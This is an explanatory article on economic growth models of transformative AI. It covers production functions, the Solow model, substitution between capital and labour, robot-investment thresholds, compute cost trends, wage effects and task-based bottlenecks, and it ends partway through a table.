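# Economic growth models of transformative AI and the bottlenecks on returns to capital

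## How growth models treat capital, labour and ideas

Economic growth models of transformative AI are sets of equations that economists use to study how output, wages and profits would change if machines could do most of the work that people do now. Growth economists wrote these equations from the 1950s onward to explain why industrial countries get steadily richer. Economists who study AI mostly keep the equations and change one or two assumptions, above all the assumption that production needs people.

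Transformative AI means AI able to replace human labour widely enough to change the long-run growth rate or the division of income between labour and capital. In their survey of the models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) define it more narrowly, as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital can drive growth on its own. Substitution matters because an economy can turn part of this year's output into more machines next year, but it cannot do that with workers, whose numbers depend on births, ageing and migration.

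### The production function

A production function is a rule that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Capital (K) covers machines, buildings and computers; labour (L) is human work; output (Y) is the value of everything the economy produces in a year. The most common version is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Here A stands for total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital. It also equals the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital, if firms compete for inputs and pay each one what its last unit adds to output. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2016) puts the average US capital share between 1948 and 2000 at 34.2 percent, so α = 0.35 is a reasonable approximation.

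The exponents add up to one, so doubling capital and labour together doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises output much less. A delivery driver with a second van, for example, can use it when the first breaks down but cannot drive both at once. With α = 0.35, doubling capital multiplies output by 2^0.35, or about 1.27, a gain of 27 percent. The gross return on a unit of capital, before depreciation, is αY/K, which falls by about 36 percent because output grows less than capital.

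These percentages look worse for investors after depreciation. On Jones's broadest measure, the US capital stock is worth about three years of output, so the gross return is 0.35/3, or 11.7 percent. If 5 percent of capital wears out each year, the net return is 6.7 percent. Doubling the capital stock lowers the gross return to 7.4 percent and the net return to 2.4 percent. Ten times the original capital would raise output to only 2.2 times its original level, and the gross return would no longer cover depreciation.

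### The Solow model

Diminishing returns of this kind are central to Robert Solow's 1956 model, which nearly every later growth model extends. *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (Solow, 1956) assumes that a society saves a fixed fraction of its output and turns all of those savings into new capital. The original paper measures output after subtracting wear on capital, and assumes a growing labour force. The textbook version, which is easier to follow with numbers, holds labour fixed and lets capital wear out.

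Suppose an economy has output of 100 and capital of 300, people save 21 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Saving adds 21 units of capital and wear removes 15, so capital grows by 6 units, or 2 percent. Output grows by only 0.35 times that, or 0.7 percent. The next year, saving rises by 0.7 percent but wear rises by 2 percent, so capital grows by less. The additions keep shrinking until capital reaches about 503 and output about 120. Saving and wear then both equal about 25 units a year, and growth stops. Economists call this the steady state.

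If technology makes each hour of work count for 2 percent more every year, the same 6 units of net investment raise capital by 2 percent. Output also rises by 2 percent, so capital remains worth three years of output. Because that ratio doesn't change, the economy can keep growing at the pace of the technology indefinitely.

Solow's predecessors Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar treated the ratio of capital to output as a technical constant, which implied that a country with spare labour could double its growth rate by doubling its saving rate. Solow (1987) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, that he found this implausible. In his own model, a higher saving rate permanently raises the level of output but raises the growth rate only temporarily. In the example, doubling saving from 21 to 42 percent eventually leaves output about 45 percent higher than it would otherwise have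 been, and growth returns to 2 percent.

AI makes two of Solow's assumptions harder to defend. The first is constant returns to scale, which he noted amounts to assuming there is no scarce input, such as land, whose supply cannot be increased. The second is that all labour and capital are employed. In his Nobel lecture, he regretted paying too little attention to whether there would be demand for the output.

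### Two percent a year

Solow applied the framework to US data and found that capital mattered less than he had expected. Output per hour of work doubled between 1909 and 1949, and he could attribute only about one-eighth of the increase to capital per worker. The other seven-eighths came from technical change in the broadest sense, including schooling and better organisation as well as inventions. Jones found a similar pattern for 1948 to 2013, when output per hour grew 2.5 percent a year, of which 2.0 points came from technology and 0.1 from a rising ratio of capital to output.

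US output per person grew steadily at about 2 percent a year between 1870 and 2014, rising nearly 17-fold from around $3,000 to more than $50,000 at 2009 prices. Jones points out, in a passage quoted by Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), that electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during this period without changing the long-run growth rate. This could mean that no single technology moves the trend, or that the trend needed all of them to continue, and the data are consistent with both. However, Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate.

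Steady growth is one of the regularities that the economist Nicholas Kaldor described in 1961, now known as the Kaldor facts. As Jones and Romer (2010) summarise them, output per worker and capital per worker grow at sustained rates, while the return to capital, the ratio of capital to output, and the shares of income paid to capital and labour stay roughly stable.

Labour-augmenting technology, the kind that makes an hour of work count for more, produces all of these at once. Write the production function as

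Y = K^α (B L)^(1−α)

where B is the amount of work one hour delivers. If B grows at 2 percent and saving lets capital keep up, then K, BL and Y all grow at 2 percent. Their ratios do not move, so neither do the shares or the return to capital. (In the Cobb-Douglas case B is just TFP in other units: 2 percent growth in B is the same thing as 1.3 percent growth in A.) Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1961 that, outside that special case, steady growth requires technology of the labour-augmenting kind. Trammell and Korinek add an economic reason why inventors should supply it. Capital piles up as output grows and labour does not, so labour becomes the scarce input, and the most profitable inventions are those that stretch the scarce input further.

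The evidence that income shares are stable has weakened considerably. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech, covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), that labour's share of US income stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put it at 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that starts in 1947. The decline began two decades before the current wave of AI, and economists have not settled on a cause, though their explanations include depreciation, housing and intellectual property. Returns to capital still diminish, since even at α = 0.47, roughly what the latest figure implies, doubling capital raises output by only 39 percent.

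Productivity growth shows no comparable break. Syverson (2026) finds that US output per hour has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, against 1.5 percent in the 2010s, but the pickup began while AI investment was still small relative to the economy. He concludes that nobody yet knows whether AI caused the pickup. Growth since the end of 2019, a period that averages over the pandemic's swings, has been 2.1 percent a year. Quartz (2026) notes that this matches the average since 1947.

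### How easily capital replaces labour

The discussion so far has used the Cobb-Douglas function, which fixes in advance how easily machines can replace people. The general measure of how easily one input can replace another is the elasticity of substitution (σ). In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, an earlier and longer version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2020) define σ as the percentage by which buyers increase their relative use of an input when it becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another. Buyers therefore shift much more towards the cheaper input when σ is 2 than when it is 0.5.

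The elasticity of substitution, σ, also determines whose share of income grows when an input becomes plentiful. Food does not substitute well for other goods, so people spent much of their income on it when it was scarce, and its share of spending fell as it became abundant. Factory goods substitute well for handmade ones, so their share of spending rose as they became abundant. At σ = 1, the dividing line between these two cases, the shares do not change.

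For capital and labour, the standard formula with a constant σ is

Y = [α K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

with each quantity measured relative to its starting level. At σ = 1 it turns into the Cobb-Douglas function. The table keeps labour fixed, sets α at 0.35 and multiplies capital.

| σ | Output with 10 times the capital (start = 100) | Output with 100 times the capital | Capital share with 10 times the capital | Gross return with 10 times the capital (start = 100) |
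|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 146 | 153 | 5% | 2 |
| 1 | 224 | 501 | 35% | 22 |
| 2 | 309 | 1,722 | 63% | 56 |

In the first row, output cannot exceed 154, however many machines the economy builds. Labour is a bottleneck, a scarce input that more of the other inputs cannot replace. Nearly all income goes to workers, and an extra machine earns almost nothing. In the middle row, output has no ceiling, but capital must grow by a larger proportion than output. Because machines also wear out, investment alone cannot sustain growth.

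In the bottom row, the gross return still falls as capital accumulates, but towards a floor at 35 percent of its starting value, rather than towards zero as in the other two rows. In 1956 Solow worked through a case with σ = 2 and found that saving alone could raise output per head without limit, with no technical progress, if saving and the productivity of capital were high enough. The example economy does not meet that condition. At the floor, each unit of capital would produce about 0.04 units of output a year. Saving 21 percent of that would replace less than 1 percent of the capital stock each year, while 5 percent wears out, so growth would eventually stop. An elasticity above 1 makes endless growth from capital possible, but only if machines produce enough to cover their own replacement and expansion.

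Most estimates put the current elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) at or below 1. Economists use models of transformative AI to study what happens if σ rises, up to the limit of perfect substitution, where a machine can take a worker's place.

### Three kinds of growth

Growth rates compound, and small differences in them become large differences in output within a working life.

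| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 15 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 |
| 5% | 14 years | 2.1 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 15 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 |

Each row describes exponential growth, in which the rate is constant and so every doubling takes the same time. A one-off jump in the growth rate from 2 to 10 percent would transform an economy, but growth at the new rate would still be exponential.

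Growth is faster than exponential when the growth rate keeps rising. If an economy grew by 2 percent in the first year, 3 percent in the second and so on up to 16 percent in the fifteenth, output would end at 3.6 times its starting level, and the next doubling would take under five years. Output on such a path gets very large but is finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek call this a Type I growth explosion.

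A Type II explosion reaches infinite output at a finite date. In the simplest example, the growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If growth starts at 2 percent a year, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, and infinitely many more doublings occur before year 50. The general term "explosive growth" covers both types.

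No real economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, and Trammell and Korinek say that physics rules out the Type II case. They treat it as a path that an economy might follow for a while, until land, energy or something else that has not mattered much recently begins to limit production. How far output gets before then is therefore more interesting than the date of the singularity, which the model produces only because it leaves out these limits.

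Growth rates have risen before. In Jones's figures for western Europe and the United States, output per person grew 0.15 percent a year between 1500 and 1820, 1.24 percent over the rest of the nineteenth century, and 1.94 percent between 1900 and 2006. Growth has been steady at 2 percent only for the last century and a half.

### What can accumulate

Ideas are the third source of growth, alongside capital and labour. Unlike the other two, ideas remain just as available to other firms when one firm uses them. Economists model the supply of ideas with an idea production function, an equation that relates new technology to research effort and existing knowledge.

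In the models above, saving adds to capital but not to labour, so in the long run the economy grows only as fast as technology makes an hour of human work more productive. If machines can do that work, saving can add to labour too, which removes the main reason to expect steady 2 percent growth. But Solow's assumption of constant returns requires that no other input is in fixed supply. Which inputs can an economy accumulate once AI does human work, and which stay scarce?

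## Capital that does the work of labour

If machines could do everything workers do, an economy could increase its supply of labour by building more of them. In *Transformative AI*, a keynote for the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) describes land as the bottleneck before industrialisation, because population could expand but land could not. Labour became the bottleneck in the industrial age, and AI able to do all human work would remove it. Whether the economy would then grow quickly depends on how much a machine produces, what it costs and how long it lasts.

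### The linear model

The simplest case is perfect substitution, in which a machine can take a worker's place at the same rate however many machines there already are:

Y = BK + wL

Here B is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year without any people, and w is what one worker adds. (B measured the productivity of an hour of work in the previous section, but it has this new meaning from here on.) Economists call this the AK model because most of them write A instead of B. A unit of output can become a unit of capital, so Trammell and Korinek interpret B as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

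If people save a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, the capital stock grows by sY − δK. Dividing by K gives a growth rate of sB + swL/K − δ. The middle term is saving out of what workers produce, and it shrinks towards zero as capital piles up. That leaves

growth rate = sB − δ

Without any technical progress, output grows at 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year, when the saving rate is 0.2, B is 0.4 and depreciation is 0.05. With a saving rate of 0.4 and B at 0.6, it grows at 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.05, or 19 percent a year, and doubles every four years.

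The return to capital no longer falls as capital accumulates. In the Solow example, doubling the capital stock cut the net return from 6.7 to 2.4 percent. Here each additional machine adds B to output, so the net return stays at B − δ, which is 35 percent in the slower case and 55 percent in the faster one. Korinek uses the same formula for the interest rate in an economy run by machines. Workers still produce as much as before while total output grows, so their share of income halves each time output doubles. Doubling takes 23 years at 3 percent growth and four years at 19 percent.

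Replacing workers does not by itself make growth faster, though. Suppose the capital in the Solow example, worth three years of output, could produce that output without workers. B would be one-third and, with the same rates of saving and wear, growth would be 0.21/3 − 0.05, or 2 percent, the same as before. The economy would no longer need better technology to keep growing, but it would not grow faster. Faster growth would require machines to produce more per unit of capital than today's machines and workers do together, or people to save more. If B were below 0.05/0.21, or about 0.24, saving would be too low to replace machines as they wore out.

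### When robots become worth building

The linear model takes the replacement of workers for granted. An older question is when anyone would choose to pay for it. Trammell and Korinek answer it with a model that draws on a 2001 working paper by the economist Robin Hanson and on later work by Sasaki. Owners of capital put a fraction z of it into equipment, such as the trucks and buildings that workers use, and the rest into robots. A "robot" here is any machine that replaces a worker, including a server that runs an AI system. Output is

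Y = A (zK)^α (L + θ(1−z)K)^(1−α)

The second bracket is effective labour, the sum of human and machine work. The conversion rate θ is the number of workers that one unit of capital can replace, so replacing one worker takes 1/θ units of capital.

Suppose nobody has built a robot yet. One more unit of capital adds αY/K to output if it becomes equipment. If it becomes robots, it adds θ workers' worth of labour, and each of those adds (1−α)Y/L. Robots are the better investment when θ(1−α)Y/L is larger than αY/K, which rearranges to

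K/L > α / ((1−α)θ)

Robots therefore become worth building once there is enough capital per worker, and the better or cheaper the robots, the sooner that happens.

In an economy with $100,000 of output and $300,000 of capital per worker, and a capital share of α = 0.35, the wage is $65,000 and equipment earns a gross return of 11.7 percent. A robot that replaces one worker earns that worker's wage, so it matches the return on equipment if it costs about $557,000. At $2 million it would earn only 3.25 percent, so investors would buy equipment instead.

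Rising wages change this even if robots never improve. On a steady growth path, the return on equipment stays at 11.7 percent while wages rise with technology. If wages grow 2 percent a year, they rise 3.6-fold in about 65 years, and the $2 million robot then yields the same return as equipment. If the robot's price also falls by 10 percent a year, this takes only ten years. The economic historian H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that high wages encourage mechanisation. Trammell and Korinek extend the argument to all work, reasoning that if machines can do every job at some finite cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable.

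Beyond the threshold, owners divide their capital so that equipment and robots earn the same. One worker is then interchangeable with 1/θ units of capital, and the production function becomes

Y = B (K + L/θ), where B = A α^α (1−α)^(1−α) θ^(1−α)

This is the linear model again, but now with an explanation of B. It rises with total factor productivity and with the conversion rate.

Crossing the threshold is not enough for rapid growth. At the threshold, a robot earns exactly what equipment earns, so B is only 0.117 in this example. With 21 percent saving, B must reach 0.24 for machines to produce enough to maintain their own stock. After the crossing, the conversion rate θ would have to triple for B to reach 0.24, rise nearly sevenfold for 0.4, and rise about twelvefold for 0.6. If θ stayed fixed and only TFP improved, at its usual 1.3 percent a year, B would take about 55 years to reach 0.24.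 Wages can therefore bring about automation on their own, but how soon growth accelerates after that depends mostly on how fast machine labour gets cheaper.

### Hanson's estimate

Hanson tried to estimate the acceleration in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. The model adds human labour and the labour of intelligent machines together, as in the restated version. Labour has an exponent of 0.25, ordinary computers 0.02, and all other capital 0.5. These add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output, as would happen if the list left out land or some other fixed factor. Hanson chose a total below 1 to keep growth exponential and the estimate conservative.

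Population grows 1.5 percent a year, general technology 1 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous decline of 34.7 percent a year. Before machines can replace workers, growth is

(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 percent

The numerator adds up the improvements that arrive from outside the model. Dividing by a number below one accounts for reinvestment, because part of any extra output becomes extra capital. Once intelligent machines do the work, labour's 0.25 moves from the slow-growing human population to the fast-improving computers:

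(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 percent

If capital could do the work of labour, the world economy would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. This change raises the numerator of the growth rate fivefold. It also halves the denominator, because labour becomes an input that people can buy with this year's output.

Growth remains fast in this model even if some jobs stay human-only. If those jobs keep an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months. But this result depends on the Cobb-Douglas form, which keeps the human jobs' share of income small and constant. If machine work were a poor substitute for those jobs, they would limit output much more.

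Hanson also cited a projection from historical growth trends, with wide uncertainty, that around 2025 the world economy would start doubling every one to two years. This has not happened, and US productivity is still growing at about its post-war average. The assumption about hardware has held up well. If prices halve every two years, a dollar buys 41 percent more computing each year, which is close to the recent trend for AI chips. Progress in using computing to replace human work across the whole economy has lagged.

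### How much labour a dollar buys

For work done on computers, θ is the amount of computation a dollar of hardware provides times the amount of useful work the software gets out of each unit of computation. Cheaper chips raise the first and better algorithms raise the second, so their gains multiply.

*Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, with an uncertainty range of 36 to 66 percent. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The calculation uses peak performance from the manufacturers' specifications and leaves out the rest of the server, so it only approximates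 the cost of a working machine.

Software progress is harder to measure. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected historical prices for running AI models on standard tests and found that the price of achieving a given score falls about five- to tenfold a year. Better hardware and competition between sellers explain part of that fall. Using only open models and adjusting for hardware prices, they attribute a threefold gain each year to better algorithms.

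A 2026 blog post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares this with two other estimates. An older one from Epoch AI is that the computation needed to train a model to a given level halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed a fourfold gain per year. The estimates are close, but Epoch's is for training a model, whereas θ depends mainly on the cost of running one, which a firm that replaces a worker pays every day.

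Improvements of 49 percent in hardware and a factor of three in software together multiply θ by about 4.5 each year. At that rate, if doing one worker's computer-based job takes $1 million of hardware today, it will take $224,000 in one year and $50,000 in two.

At these speeds, it matters whether a growth rate is an annual increase or a continuous rate. Davidson and co-authors use rates of 37 percent for hardware and 110 percent for software in their 2026 work on automated research. If these are annual increases, they multiply to 1.37 × 2.10, or 2.9 per year, and the machine costs $121,000 after two years. If they are continuous rates, they give e^1.47, or 4.3 per year, which nearly matches the calculation above.

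Neither version measures how fast θ is rising for the economy as a whole. Test scores are a poor measure of performance on a job, and the price of reaching a given score falls fastest for tasks AI can already do. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on difficult tests has come from using more expensive models. Physical work also has costs that better algorithms don't reduce. Suppose computing makes up half the price of a robot, and motors, batteries and a body the other half. After two years of computing costs falling at the faster rate, the robot would still cost 52 percent of its original price. Even if computing were free, θ for that kind of work would only double.

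The present boom in data centres can also be mistaken for self-reproducing capital. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Cheaper computing accounts for a factor of about 1.5, so spending on chips grows by roughly two-thirds a year. Most of this growth is possible because AI is still a small part of the economy and can draw on savings from the rest of it. In the linear model, the output of machines funds the building of more machines and no workers are needed to build them, whereas chip factories and construction sites still need many people.

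### From exponential to faster-than-exponential growth

If θ stops improving, B stops rising and the linear economy settles into exponential growth at the rate sB − δ. If θ keeps improving, the growth rate keeps rising. Output is approximately BK, so a rising B speeds up capital accumulation and makes existing capital more productive.

The table starts from the 3 percent case, with a saving rate of 0.2 and depreciation of 0.05, and B rises by 10 percent a year. In the equipment-and-robots model with constant TFP, θ would have to rise by about 16 percent a year for B to grow that fast.

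| Year | B | Growth of capital | Growth of output | Growth of output if B had stayed at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 3% | 13% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.64 | 8% | 19% | 3% |
| 10 | 1.04 | 16% | 27% | 3% |
| 15 | 1.67 | 28% | 41% | 3% |

This is a Type I explosion. Trammell and Korinek expect inventors to push the economy in this direction because, once capital can do all the work, there is so much more capital than labour that improving capital pays better.

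Reaching infinite output at a finite date requires something more, such as a B that rises faster the more the economy produces. Machines that do research could create that feedback, and so could learning from experience. Hanson tried a version in which technology improves with cumulative production, and chose its parameters to reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. Lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241, and raising that of computers by the same amount, cut the doubling time to 13 months. At 0.24 the model had no steady growth path. It is too sensitive to forecast a growth rate, but it shows how much the conservative estimate depends on assuming that technical progress is independent of output.

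### Close but imperfect substitutes

Perfect substitution is an extreme assumption, but any σ above 1 keeps output per unit of capital above a minimum, as in the earlier example with σ = 2. That minimum takes the place of B in the growth formula.

In that example the floor was about 0.04, far below the 0.24 the economy needed. Machines six times as productive would lift it just above 0.24, and capital could then sustain growth without further help from labour. A lower σ therefore raises the productivity that machines need, but once they reach it, the growth rate still settles at the saving rate times the floor, minus depreciation, and labour's share of income still goes to zero.

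### Automating only the production of capital

To multiply without limit, machines must be able to make more machines, but not necessarily to do other work such as cutting hair or teaching children. Ray and Mookherjee (2021) work out the exact condition, which they call self-replication, in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*.

In the main example, factories make robots from ordinary machinery and labour, and the labour can come from humans or other robots. Machinery and labour are poor substitutes (σ = 0.5), so even with unlimited machinery, one worker's labour can make at most two robots' worth of services. If each robot does the work of m humans, it can make at most 2m robots, so the robot population can sustain itself only if m is above one-half. If σ in robot-making is 1 or higher, any positive m is enough, because extra machinery can make up for unproductive robots.

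When robots fail the test, making them always takes some human labour, so their price rises with wages and automation stays limited. In the example, workers keep half of national income for ever. When robots pass, their price can't rise without limit relative to that of ordinary machinery. If some households are also patient enough to keep saving, the economy grows without limit, wages rise relative to the price of robots, and firms automate every sector that keeps growing. None of this requires technical progress. Moving to jobs that robots do badly preserves workers' share of income only if spending shifts strongly towards what those jobs produce as people get richer.

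The argument assumes that robots can do every task at some cost. Trammell and Korinek consider what happens if robots can make capital goods but cannot replace people in making consumer goods. Capital then grows at a rate of sB − δ, where s is now the fraction of capital that builds more capital, and the rest works alongside people in a Cobb-Douglas consumer sector. If capital grows at 19 percent a year, consumption grows at only about 6 percent, because capital has an exponent of 0.35 in that sector's production function. Workers receive 65 percent of the sector's income.

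Fast growth with a stable labour share is therefore possible, but only when σ in the consumer sector is exactly 1, which is why Trammell and Korinek set the case aside. If σ is above 1, labour's share falls to zero. If it is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, and consumption grows only as fast as technology makes people's work more productive, no matter how many machines the capital sector builds.

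### What happens to wages

The decline of labour's share of income is among the most robust results in these models, but it does not determine whether workers earn more or less, because their total earnings can rise or fall while shrinking as a fraction of a rapidly growing economy.

In the equipment-and-robots model, a worker past the threshold earns the cost of renting a machine that could do the same job. The wage is therefore the gross return on capital times the price of the machine, or B/θ. Doubling θ halves the price of the machine but raises the return on capital by 57 percent, because robots have become a better investment. The wage falls by 22 percent, from $65,000 to $51,000 if it started at the threshold. Workers lose because investors move capital into robots and out of the equipment that made workers productive, an effect that Trammell and Korinek describe as labour-depleting.

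General technical progress raises wages in this model, and they rise overall if TFP grows faster than α times the growth rate of θ. With TFP growing at 1.3 percent a year, θ can rise by at most 3.7 percent a year before wages start to fall. Chips are improving many times faster than that, even on the most cautious estimates, so anyone who expects wages to rise has to expect much faster TFP growth, a much slower decline in the cost of whole robots, or some lasting difference between human and machine work.

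Wages benefit greatly if capital remains an imperfect substitute for labour. When σ is above 1 but finite and only capital improves, wages grow at the growth rate of output divided by σ. If output grows at 19 percent, wages grow at 9.5 percent when σ is 2 and at 1.9 percent when it is 10. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If immigrants have exactly the same skills as residents, wages return to their original level once investment catches up. If their skills differ, residents gain as a group, though some of them may lose.

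Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more reassuring result even with perfect substitution. In this model, AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power. Output becomes a sum of computing power and human skill, with each skill measured by the computation needed to replace it. The cost of that computation caps wages, but total wages cannot fall below their level before AI, because workers could always form a separate economy without AI and produce what they used to produce.

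The two results conflict because the models differ in what workers need to do their jobs. Restrepo's economy starts with no computing power and has no other scarce input, so a group of workers could leave and lose nothing. In the equipment-and-robots model, workers who left would still need trucks and buildings, and the owners would charge them the higher return that robots now earn. Restrepo notes that his argument fails when other finite resources matter, and land would be an obvious example. His reassuring result therefore fits work that people can do with little capital better than it fits most present-day jobs.

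Falling wages can also reduce growth. Sachs et al. find that more productive robots can, after a generation, lower total output and leave all later generations worse off, because workers who compete with robots earn less. This is most likely when people discount the future heavily and robot-made goods are close substitutes for human-made ones. In Hanson's model, wages fall as fast as computer prices once machines do most jobs, but human incomes can still rise quickly if people continue to own a constant fraction of the capital stock.

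Wages do not necessarily start falling when automation begins. In Hanson's model, they rise with the economy while computers do only a few jobs, because each job that computers do well makes the remaining human jobs more valuable. Restrepo finds that this period can end abruptly. If computing power is plentiful but nobody has found an algorithm for some essential task, the people who can do that task earn a premium until someone finds one, and their wages then drop immediately to the cost of the equivalent computing power.

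## Why partly automated economies stay limited by their slowest tasks

In the equipment-and-robots model, a robot can do any kind of work at the same conversion rate, θ, but real machines are much better at some kinds of work than others. AI writes code cheaply, but a robot that could rewire an old house would be very expensive, if anyone could build one at all. Most products need both kinds of work, so economists who study automation divide production into tasks and let the conversion rate differ between them. The effect of automation then depends on whether plentiful machine work can make up for a shortage of human work.

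### From workers to tasks

Joseph Zeira published the basic model in 1998. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) presents a simple version in which people do some tasks, machines do the rest, and a Cobb-Douglas function combines all the tasks into output. Adding up the tasks in each group gives the standard production function Y = A K^α L^(1−α), in which the exponent on capital, α, is also the share of tasks, weighted by importance, that machines do.

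Automation therefore raises α. Long-run growth in output per worker equals the growth rate of A divided by 1−α, so if A grows at 1.3 percent a year, output per worker grows at 2 percent when α is 0.35, 2.6 percent when it is 0.5 and 4.3 percent when it is 0.7. Growth speeds up because more of production relies on an input that people can buy with last year's output.

Two centuries of automation should already have had this effect, but growth and the capital share were roughly stable for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed that researchers also invent new tasks, which people do at first. If new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, the automated share (f) stays constant, and so do growth and the capital share.

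Aghion and his co-authors changed the way tasks combine instead:

Y = A [sum of X_i^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks]^(σ/(σ−1)), where X_i = L_i + θ_i K_i

X_i is the amount of task i that the economy completes. Within a task, machines and people are interchangeable at the rate θ_i. Here σ describes substitution between tasks, and its value can differ from that of the σ used for capital and labour in the earlier sections. It is below 1, so more of one task is a poor replacement for another. For example, a hospital with unlimited record-keeping and too few nurses can't treat many patients. Nursing is then a weak link, an essential task that limits total output however good the other tasks become. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model made this idea well known among economists. The model is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, as Conversable Economist explains.

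### When a machine takes over a task

A firm gives a task to whichever is cheaper. Machines take it over when

θ_i × wage > yearly cost of one unit of capital

In the earlier example, with a wage of $65,000 and a gross return of 11.7 percent, a robot had to cost less than about $557,000 to replace one worker. The same threshold applies to each task separately. A $20,000 system that does one bookkeeper's work is well below the threshold, but a $2 million nursing robot is too expensive even if it does the job perfectly.

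In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) connect this rule with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Evolution improved human walking, vision and dexterity over millions of years, but not skill at chess or matrix algebra. Machines therefore tend to take over calculation early, and the tasks left to people include many that almost anyone can do.

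Automation can also be possible long before it is profitable. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of the systems halved every year. That forecast now looks too slow for purely digital work, where better chips and algorithms have together cut costs by more than half each year. It is more believable for work that also needs cameras, machinery and installation.

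### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farming is the standard example. As food became abundant, its share of spending fell and the money went to things that improve slowly, including many services. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease because the slow industries become steadily more expensive relative to everything else. Aghion and colleagues write that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

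The task model produces the same shift between machine work and human work. With σ = 0.5, and one unit of capital doing one worker's job in every automated task, the production function simplifies to

Y = A / (f²/K + (1−f)²/L)

Suppose A is 1 and there are 100 workers.

| Automated share (f) | Capital | Output | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 300 | 25% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 387 | 3% |
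| 75% | 3,000 | 1,231 | 23% |

Consider a model economy with 100 workers and 300 machines, in which machines do half the tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If each worker or machine can produce one unit of any task assigned to it, output is 300. Ten times as many machines, doing the same half of the tasks, raise output by only 29 percent, to 387, and no number of machines could raise it past 400. Machine work becomes so cheap that capital's share of income falls from 25 percent to 3 percent, and the other 97 percent goes to workers. If machines then also take over half of the remaining tasks, output roughly triples and capital's share recovers to 23 percent.

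Adding machines therefore lowers the capital share, while automating more tasks raises it. Aghion and colleagues point out that automation works here like an improvement in labour. It spreads the machines over more tasks and concentrates the workers on fewer, which makes each worker more valuable. Total wages in the example rise from 225 to 947, whereas better robots could cut wages when they were perfect substitutes for people in all work.

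Jones uses radiology as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more, because their job involves more than reading scans. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since AI may take over every task in the job. Similar effects can appear between occupations. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Wages in cognitive jobs end up 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in all other jobs end up 34 percent higher.

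### What infinitely productive software would add

How much could an economy gain if some of its tasks became free and unlimited? Jones and Tonetti derive a simple answer. Let c be the cost share of those tasks, meaning the fraction of all spending that goes to them today, and measure every quantity relative to its current level:

Y = [c X_auto^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−c) X_rest^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. As X_auto grows towards infinity, the first term shrinks to zero. If the other tasks stay at their current level, X_rest is 1, and output becomes

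(1−c)^(σ/(σ−1)) = (1/(1−c))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the formula works like travel time. If 20 minutes of an hour's drive are on the motorway, an infinitely fast motorway still leaves 40 minutes on ordinary roads. The driver can then make 50 percent more trips in the same time.

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labour, work a person could do remotely on a computer, at half of labour income and therefore one-third of all income.

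| σ | Gain from infinite software (c = 2%) | Gain from infinite cognitive labour (c = one-third) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
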